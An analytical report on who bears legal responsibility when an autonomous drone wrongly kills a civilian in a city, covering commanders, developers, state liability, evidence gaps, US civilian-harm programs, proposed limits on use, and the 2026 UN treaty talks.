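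Even then, prosecutors would face the unsettled question of whether the tenant's death was incidental harm or the result of an attack on the tenant. The law professor Jens Ohlin warns that if recklessness counted as intent, ordinary incidental harm would become criminal, since an attacker who bombs a gunner often knows that bystanders will die. Hathaway and Khan treat incidental harm as a separate matter, but autonomous weapons make it harder to separate. Wood classes people whom a drone mistakes for fighters as incidental harm, which would make the tenant's death a question of proportionality. But if the ICRC is right that each engagement is a separate attack, the tenant was the target of an attack.

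Prosecutors can sometimes charge murder instead. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murdering the 298 people aboard Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The crew that fired probably took the plane for a military aircraft. Heller had argued that an attack made under such an honest mistake was murder but not a war crime. The court found that the men had no legal right to take part in the fighting. Regular soldiers have that right, which normally protects them from a murder charge for acts that the laws of war allow.

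### The commander

Commanders answer for their orders. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that a person shares responsibility for a crime if they ordered an act while aware of a substantial likelihood that soldiers would commit the crime in carrying it out. Under the Rome Statute, commanders are also responsible for crimes they did not order if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, an unusually low standard for such a serious charge.

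Both rules apply only if someone else has committed a crime. The drone cannot commit one because it has no state of mind, and the sergeant has not committed one. The rule that holds commanders responsible for carelessly letting their soldiers murder therefore does not cover a commander who carelessly sends a faulty drone into an occupied building.

The commander's recklessness may be easier to prove than the sergeant's. Alex Whiting, a former war crimes prosecutor, thinks the clearest case would be a commander who had time to reflect but was indifferent to whether the targets were civilian. Soldiers in a firefight rarely have that time, but an officer who sets a drone's target profile at headquarters usually does. Autonomous weapons could therefore shift the decisive choice from soldiers to officers, whose recklessness is harder to excuse.

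A known error rate also matters more when one commander launches many drones. Suppose tests show that one in ten of the people the drone shoots is a civilian. The chance of killing at least one civilian is then 10 percent for one shooting and 99.5 percent for 50, if the errors are independent. The Rome Statute treats people as intending a result if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". No court has decided whether this covers such a commander. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew some civilians would die, even though nobody could have predicted the tenant's death. The defense would answer that the commander directed every attack at fighters.

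### The developer and the weapons review

An engineer who knowingly helped an army shoot civilians could be guilty of a war crime, but a programmer whose training images included too few curtain rails is at most negligent. The tenant's family could sue the company for selling a defective product, though in the United States that would probably fail. In a similar case of misidentification, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and relatives of the passengers sued the American government and companies that had built the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims, holding that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against.

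The state should have reviewed the drone's legality before the battalion received it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not bound by the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 imposes a duty on states and does not create a crime, so no mental element has to be proved. Its weakness is that each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Few states have publicly described a regular procedure.

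Reviewers also judge a weapon for the uses they expect. If they approved the drone for clearing military bunkers, they may never have tested it in a furnished flat. Its errors may change whenever engineers retrain the software, so an approval can soon be out of date. The family could still use the review as evidence. If reviewers noted that the software confused household objects with rifles and the army never warned its battalions, the army failed to act on a known problem.

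### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and usually nobody has to prove intent. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, set out the principle that a state that breaches international law must make full reparation. Reparation can include compensation and an acknowledgment of the wrong. Hathaway and Khan note that this responsibility may be wider than criminal liability, so a state can be in breach when no individual is guilty.

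The family would still have to show a breach. The lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes honest but unreasonable mistakes, which break the law because the attacker failed to take feasible precautions, from honest and reasonable ones, which do not by themselves break it. He thinks the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was probably an unreasonable mistake, since the attackers could have checked their outdated map in many ways. If the army had tested the drone thoroughly in furnished flats and found no problem with curtain rails, it could call the tenant's death a reasonable mistake and owe the family nothing.

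A second such death would be harder to excuse, because every copy of the drone has the same fault and one confirmed error gives the army notice of a defect in all of them. Hathaway and Khan point out that war crimes law examines one incident at a time and has no mechanism for repeated errors from a faulty system. Hathaway, who wrote their article's proposals without Khan, argues that more prosecutions would not correct such systems and that the law should stress states' duty to correct them. The article does not cover artificial intelligence in detail, but it raises the question of whether states would have to detect and fix the errors of AI systems they use in war.

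Families can seldom enforce a state's duties. International claims mostly belong to states, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. American law bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. Iran did take the Vincennes case to the court, in a dispute where the ship that fired and the people on the plane were known. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without admitting liability.

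Most families depend on voluntary payments. Congress has allowed up to $3 million a year for these payments since 2018. According to Airwars' *U.S. declares its military actions worldwide killed no civilians in 2022*, the U.S. military made no payments in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that the problem goes deeper than defects in the law. In his view, armies can fight justly only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for wrongful deaths. Programmers cannot fairly answer for choices they could not predict, particularly if they warned the army about the risk. Commanders cannot fairly answer for choices that their orders did not determine. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them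 to child soldiers, who act too independently for anyone else to control but cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

Wood and the ICRC, who disagree about much else, both hold that the people who use the weapon remain responsible. This is a good answer for a drone with a fixed target profile, because the people who chose the profile, area and period accepted a risk they could estimate. Sparrow had more independent machines in mind, but a commander who sent a machine into an occupied building when nobody could predict its behavior would be to blame simply for deciding to launch it.

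The gap is most serious when knowledge is spread among different people. The testers may know about the curtain rails, the planners may know that families live in the block, and the sergeant may know neither. No single person then knows enough for a criminal conviction, although the army as a whole has all the facts.

Another reply is that existing law already leaves most human errors unpunished. Hathaway and Khan know of no American service member who has faced criminal punishment for the mistakes they studied in counterterrorism campaigns. They found no disciplinary action in more than 215 cases in Iraq and Syria where the military accepted that it had harmed civilians, and just under 12 percent of those cases led to a full investigation. Autonomous weapons did not create this problem, but that is a poor defense of them, because a commander who sends an autonomous drone may face even less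 risk of punishment than a pilot does now.

In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation of the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and proposed making states strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. A 1972 treaty already makes a state that launches a space object pay for damage the object does on the ground, however careful the state was. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended her proposal to lawful attacks with any weapon. Without that extension, states would pay only for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, which would give them a reason to use a bomb instead, even when an autonomous weapon would kill fewer people.

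Kariuki's law school dissertation, *Code and Compliance* (2025), proposes borrowing the tests for causation from ordinary negligence cases. If a state sent the weapon into a city, it would be liable for any death that would not have happened without the weapon. If the weapon was launched elsewhere and then struck in a city, liability would depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. Under either test, a victim's family would not have to prove what anyone was thinking, but would still have to prove that the state's weapon killed the victim.

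### Evidence in a ruined district

Suppose that an hour after the shooting, a bomb brings down the tower block. The tenant's body lies under several floors, and a bullet wound is the only sign that this death differed from the others in the building. If rescuers recover the body months later, the morgue may record it as crushed. Survivors remember drones, shells and aircraft from more than one army. Investigators may not be able to tell from a fragment who owned a drone, because opposing armies can buy the same commercial parts. In Mosul, the Associated Press could not establish who had killed about a third of the dead.

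Governments can also lose track of whose weapon killed a civilian. In 2021 the United States had to withdraw and reissue its annual report on civilian casualties after Airwars found that the US had accepted responsibility for strikes by Britain, Australia and other allies. The annual reports cover only weapons that Americans operated, but 108 of the 122 operations in Syria that US Central Command announced in December 2022 involved partner forces. A state is responsible for a partner force that acts on its instructions or under its control. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a militia launched a drone using American software and intelligence.

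Investigators seldom visit bomb sites. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* describes a Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School study of official investigations. The files that *The New York Times* obtained are mostly initial assessments, a quicker step used to decide whether a report of harm is credible.

| American military records | Cases | Investigators visited the site | Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses |
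|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, 2002–2015 | 228 | 16% | 21.5% |
| Assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria, 2014–2018 | 1,311 | 1 case | 2 cases |

Officers rejected about 1,100 of the 1,311 reports in the second group. They could reject a report without showing that nobody had died. In February 2017, for example, the military received a report that a strike in al-Bab, Syria, had killed 12 civilians. The officer who assessed it found three strikes in the area but no footage or chat logs, and recommended closing the case. The military publicly cited insufficient information and did not mention that its own records were missing.

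When video of a strike existed, aircrews had recorded it to check damage to the enemy, and it often ended before rescuers recovered bodies. An unpublished Pentagon study found that in 90 percent of the cases it analyzed in Afghanistan, initial assessments from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later identified. The figure cannot be applied to strikes that no ground forces investigated, though errors in those strikes would stay hidden.

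### What the drone's own records could add

An autonomous drone could record much that soldiers forget or hide. It could store its picture of the tenant, the time and place, the software's score for "person with rifle", the score required to fire, and the name of whoever set that threshold. The tenant's family would then know which army's drone had fired and who had set the rules for shooting.

Such records could also expose false denials. In June 2018, strikes on a Syrian village killed 12 civilians, ten of them children by Airwars' count. Central Command first rejected the report, saying it had conducted no strikes in the area. It acknowledged the deaths more than five years later, after Human Rights Watch investigated.

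The records would only partly explain why the drone fired. A high score shows that the software matched the picture to a rifle, but not which features produced the match. Engineers with the same software could erase the curtain rail from the picture and see whether the score fell, but nobody can test a soldier's memory that way. The settings may matter more to a court, because they show what risk somebody accepted. But the drone would log the tenant as an armed person, and, as with the American strike files, the error would probably go uncorrected unless an outsider disputed it.

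Many drones also destroy their records. A loitering munition explodes with its memory on board, and jamming or concrete walls may prevent it from transmitting data first. Ukrainian investigators could read the code of Russian drones recovered after attacks on Zaporizhzhia only because the Russians had not encrypted it.

The army that fired the weapon would normally hold its logs, perhaps together with the manufacturer, and decide who could see them. American units' handling of strike footage is a discouraging precedent. Rules required them to preserve it, but some lost it and others could not or would not find it. In one Mosul case, an officer was about to reject a report of harm when repeated requests turned up a video showing civilians caught in the blast.

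Outsiders have had even less access. Hathaway and Khan could study the assessments only because Khan had sued the Pentagon for them. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were demanding the Pentagon's findings in July 2026, more than four months after the strike on the school in Minab. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), which examined that November whether the strike had broken the law, relied on the evidence available. An autonomous weapon's logs would help a family only if someone independent of the army had a right to see them.

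### The American civilian-harm offices

Logs are also little use unless an army employs people to look for its mistakes. The United States had begun to do so. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The strategy called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Pentagon opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 and planned to start using a shared data system for civilian harm in October 2025.

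Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection program in 2025. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the program's staff fell from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had one when the war with Iran began. Its leaders had warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

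Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine. Defense officials told Turse that its staff cannot investigate major incidents such as the one in Minab. The center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The main weakness of the old assessments was that almost nobody visited the site, and faster assessments would not fix that.

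The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives and had stopped funding the data system. It concluded that the department might not be complying with a civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. In April 2026 he nevertheless proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff, and senior commanders supported the idea, but in August Defense One still described a revival as only possible.

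The United States has also withdrawn from some work with allies. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation to a September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters of a multinational group on civilian harm that it had helped found. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, finds little interest within the administration in making amends to civilians harmed in war.

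The Pentagon still publishes casualty figures. It acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026)). Federal law also requires it to give the public a way to report civilian casualties. If the drone was American, the tenant's family could report the shooting, but they would probably need to know that a drone had fired. The drone's log would also list the tenant as a fighter.

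## Which limits on use would make compliance possible in a city

The tenant with the curtain rail would have survived if the commander had sent a drone that could strike only tanks, or if a person had checked each shot. The opposing sides come closest to agreeing on limits like these. Wood argues that a less predictable weapon has fewer lawful uses, and the ICRC would let armies use predictable autonomous weapons against objects under strict conditions. The sides still disagree about how much the law already requires, and it is unclear whether a weapon that met every condition would be much use in a city.

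### How the limits work

Most autonomous weapons in service already operate under limits. According to the ICRC, many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who watches them and can intervene.

Restricting targets to military objectives by nature keeps their legal status stable after launch, but it rules out much of what an attacker wants to hit in a city, such as a flat used by a gunner or a bus carrying troops. Armed groups own few tanks, and in Mosul ISIS bolted steel plates onto ordinary trucks and packed them with explosives. Such a truck is arguably a military objective by nature, but an autonomous weapon that identified it by shape might also strike a truck delivering sheet metal.

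A ban on targeting people would restrict what may trigger a weapon. A munition that homes on a tank could still lawfully kill the crew, but one triggered by a person's outline would be illegal.

Limits on area and time reduce the number of civilian objects that the weapon can mistake for a target. Suppose a munition is looking for tanks in a district where 50 civilian trucks stand in each square kilometer and ten more drive in every minute. If the software mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a tank, and its errors are independent, the risk grows quickly with the size and length of the search:

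| Area and time searched | Civilian trucks in view | Chance of at least one wrongful match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometer, 1 minute | 60 | 6% |
| 1 square kilometer, 20 minutes | 250 | 22% |
| 4 square kilometers, 1 minute | 240 | 21% |
| 4 square kilometers, 20 minutes | 1,000 | 63% |

A cap on strikes limits the damage from a fault but does not make the first strike more accurate. If one in ten of the people a drone shoots is a civilian, limiting it to five people instead of 50 lowers the chance of killing at least one civilian from 99.5 to 41 percent. A cap also gives an operator time to see what the weapon hit before allowing it to continue. The cap has to cover the whole operation, because a commander who launches 50 munitions with one warhead each has authorized 50 strikes.

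These sums depend on accurate error rates, so testing has to resemble the intended use. The ICRC wants users to know how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors, and it wants a new legal review whenever a software change alters how the weapon selects targets. An army could also fly the munition unarmed over the district and record everything it would have struck. This would reveal errors caused by local trucks and rooftops, but the results might be out of date within days if the fighting changed the streets.

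### Whether a district is ever empty

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Even long sieges seldom empty a city of them. In March 2023, after seven months of fighting, Ukraine's deputy prime minister Iryna Vereshchuk said that fewer than 4,000 civilians remained in Bakhmut, 38 of them children. About 70,000 people had lived there before the war. Shortly before Russian forces took Avdiivka in February 2024, local officials counted fewer than 1,000 people in a town that once had about 32,000.

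Between 3 and 6 percent of the residents had therefore stayed, although they had months to leave and the government urged them to go. Far more remained in Mosul, where the government had told people to stay. If 5 percent stayed in a megacity district of 200,000, 10,000 civilians would be left. Suppose 500 fighters were hiding among them. A classifier with 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would flag 475 fighters and 100 civilians, so about one in six people flagged would be a civilian.

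Evacuation helps much more when the munition searches for tanks. Most of the people who stay are on foot or in basements and do not match the target profile, though the blast could still kill them. Most of the traffic is gone, but some of the remaining vehicles may look military. Ukrainian police, for example, have used armored vehicles to bring residents out of front-line towns.

An attacker also needs a way to tell that a district is empty. Cameras cannot see into basements, and the average number of people per house in a neighborhood can be badly wrong for a particular house, as it could be in Gaza. A commander can reasonably treat an evacuation as evidence that few civilians remain, but not that none do.

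The ICRC's proposed limit is stricter still, because it would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians "or civilian objects" are present. An empty block of flats is a civilian object unless somebody is using it for military action. Applied literally, the limit would rule out every autonomous strike in a city, including shooting down drones that are about to hit the flats.

### When supervision stops counting

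A supervisor needs time to understand what the weapon is about to do. An incoming attack drone flying at 50 meters per second takes 100 seconds to cover five kilometers, which is long enough to check a radar track and call off the shot. A mortar shell covering its last two kilometers at 250 meters per second takes eight seconds. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a vehicle from 100 meters away arrives in about 0.4 seconds, so the crew can only decide beforehand whether to leave the defenses switched on.

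The ICRC holds that a weapon's speed cannot excuse its user from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Using an automatic defense against an incoming grenade gives up no feasible check, because no slower weapon would stop the grenade. But an army that sends fast drones after fighters who will be in the same building an hour later skips a check it could have made.

Supervision also fails if one person has too much to watch. Suppose one operator supervises 50 drones, and each finds a possible target every five minutes. The operator has six seconds per target, less than a third of the time that Lavender's reviewers reportedly spent on each name. People tend to defer to machines, so the operator might catch few errors even with more time.

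Distance matters mainly because of the radio link. Designers can make a drone hold fire or carry on when it loses the link. If it holds fire, the operator keeps control, but jamming and tall buildings will often make the drone useless. If it carries on, no one supervises it in the streets where supervision is most needed. The ICRC would require that a person be able to intervene wherever feasible, and that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself where intervention is not feasible.

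### Six uses in a city

The limits can be tested on six uses. Wood's permissive reading counts expected mistakes as incidental harm, while the ICRC's strict reading requires every possible strike to be lawful.

| Use | Permissive reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down incoming drones | Lawful | Lawful if aircraft that could trigger it stay away |
| Active protection of a vehicle | Lawful | Lawful if the crew limits when it is on |
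| Munition hunting tanks in an evacuated district | Lawful | Probably lawful with a small area, a short search and a self-destruct mechanism |
| Same munition among civilian trucks | Lawful only if errors are rare and no better weapon is available | Unlawful if trucks could reasonably be expected to trigger it |
| Robot that clears a building and chooses whom to shoot | Rarely lawful | Almost certainly unlawful |
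| Swarm hunting fighters in an inhabited quarter | Unlawful with present technology | Unlawful |

Shooting down a drone counts as an attack, because Additional Protocol I covers acts of violence "in offence or in defence". An attack drone is military by nature, and few civilian objects resemble one except aircraft and other drones. Confusing them can be deadly. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defense crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and killed all 176 people on board. An automatic system could make the same error. Closing the airspace and setting limits on height and speed would remove most of the risk. Wreckage may still kill people below, but usually fewer than the drone would have killed by reaching its target. An operator with 100 seconds to spare could also let a drone pass if it was heading for open ground.

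Active protection systems use radar and small launchers on a vehicle to destroy an incoming missile just before it hits. Israel has used one, Trophy, on its tanks in Gaza. Such a system is unlikely to mistake a pedestrian for a missile, so distinction is a minor problem. The main danger is to people standing beside the vehicle when the launcher fires, which a crew can reduce by staying away from crowds or switching the system off. Some systems also calculate where the shot came from. If the tank's gun automatically fired back, it would be shooting into a flat at a person nobody had checked, which the strict reading would forbid.

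The munition hunting tanks could be limited in the way sensor-fused artillery shells are. Such a shell typically releases two submunitions, which scan the ground for a few seconds as they fall. Each either strikes a vehicle that matches its target profile or destroys itself. The treaty that bans cluster munitions exempts such shells if they carry fewer than ten submunitions and meet other conditions, including that each submunition attacks a single object. A munition with these limits could satisfy both readings over a district that most residents had left. Using a loitering munition to search the same district for twenty minutes would require better evidence about who was still driving there.

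When civilian trucks are present, whether the munition can lawfully be used depends on what the user knows. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy vehicles could trigger it, so an army that has not tested the munition against local trucks would fail that standard. Wood would weigh the expected errors against the value of destroying the tanks. But Article 57 also requires attackers to consider other weapons, and in Ukraine pilots can mark a vehicle and let the drone finish the attack. Where such drones are available and a pilot can get a view of the target, using the autonomous munition should usually be unlawful under the permissive reading too.

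A robot clearing a building comes closest to delivering the humanitarian benefits promised for autonomous weapons, but nearly all of that benefit remains if the robot navigates on its own and a person decides when it fires. If it loses its link to the operator, it can wait or withdraw, and usually the worst outcome is that the army loses a robot. The case for letting it fire without human approval is therefore weak unless soldiers are under fire beside it. Even then, it would have to fire only at people who were shooting, and those people could include a resident defending a flat against looters.

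The swarm breaks almost every limit. It targets people, searches a wide area for a long time, operates among civilians, and behaves in ways that are hard to predict. Wood's rule of attacking only people who use weapons would reduce the errors, but a swarm that followed it would no longer target fighters in general. Even on the permissive reading, an army could lawfully use the swarm only if it had evidence from inhabited streets that the swarm seldom shoots the wrong people and that it spares the wounded. No army has published such evidence.

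### The ICRC's treaty and the precedent of mines

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, under effective human supervision and within limits on area, duration, number of strikes and the presence of civilians. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording for the ban on targeting people that covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

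Mines are the main precedent for trying to make an autonomous weapon acceptable by limiting its use. States restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996, when they required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. A year later, most states decided that restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. This supports the ICRC's view that armies will not reliably follow such limits when the targets are people. The comparison is imperfect, because a mine may lie in the ground for decades while a drone's battery runs out within hours. But a limit that a commander can change before each launch is easier to drop under pressure than one built into the weapon.

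The ICRC also argues that bans work best when they are adopted before armies start using a weapon, as with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The chance to do this for autonomous weapons may be passing, because autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 if the account of the Bakhmut test is accurate.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not require anyone to approve each strike. The directive does not ban any type of target. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

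Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming objects, so the drone defense and the active protection system would not need this review. The tank munition, the robot and the swarm would need it, but officials could approve all three. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive at any time.

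### The experts' report of September 2026

The UN expert group's report contains some of the same limits, but it is not binding. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting that month at which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed what states had agreed by consensus. The report affirms that humanitarian law applies and requires control and human judgment, and it includes measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life.

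By the final session, the draft had lost two of the limits that matter most in a city. The ICRC noted that the July draft did not ban targeting people and had dropped the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, which was still in the December 2025 text. The draft did prohibit using weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit, and it called for testing in realistic and variable environments. Austria later complained that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and the technical details of testing. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to exercise human control in practice.

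Supporters of a treaty still saw the text as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it sufficient for that purpose, although it did not fully reflect the group's progress. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiating, up from 42 a year earlier.

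### The November conference and the main military powers

The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028 and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

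The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September it had praised the report's treatment of human judgment and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, through technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. That approach could produce useful detail on testing and supervision, but no state would have to follow the resulting norms.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts human control in principle but wants each state to decide what form that control takes, so a state could count a commander's decision to launch a swarm as control.

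China welcomed the report and said that it supported developing rules within the convention, but the limits it has proposed are narrow. In a 2022 working paper, it said that states should prohibit weapons with a set of features, one of which is that they cannot be stopped once launched. A swarm that could be stopped after launch would fall outside that description, even if its operator could see very little.

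Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing a binding treaty, according to a short news item that gives little detail (Mills, 2026, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*). Israel already relies on Trophy and other autonomous defenses of the kind that would be easiest to exempt from a ban.

Ukraine's position is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, groups Ukraine with European and NATO states. Ukraine is testing its own autonomous weapons. A new protocol to the convention would bind only the states that accepted it, so Ukraine could not count on Russia being bound by the same limits.
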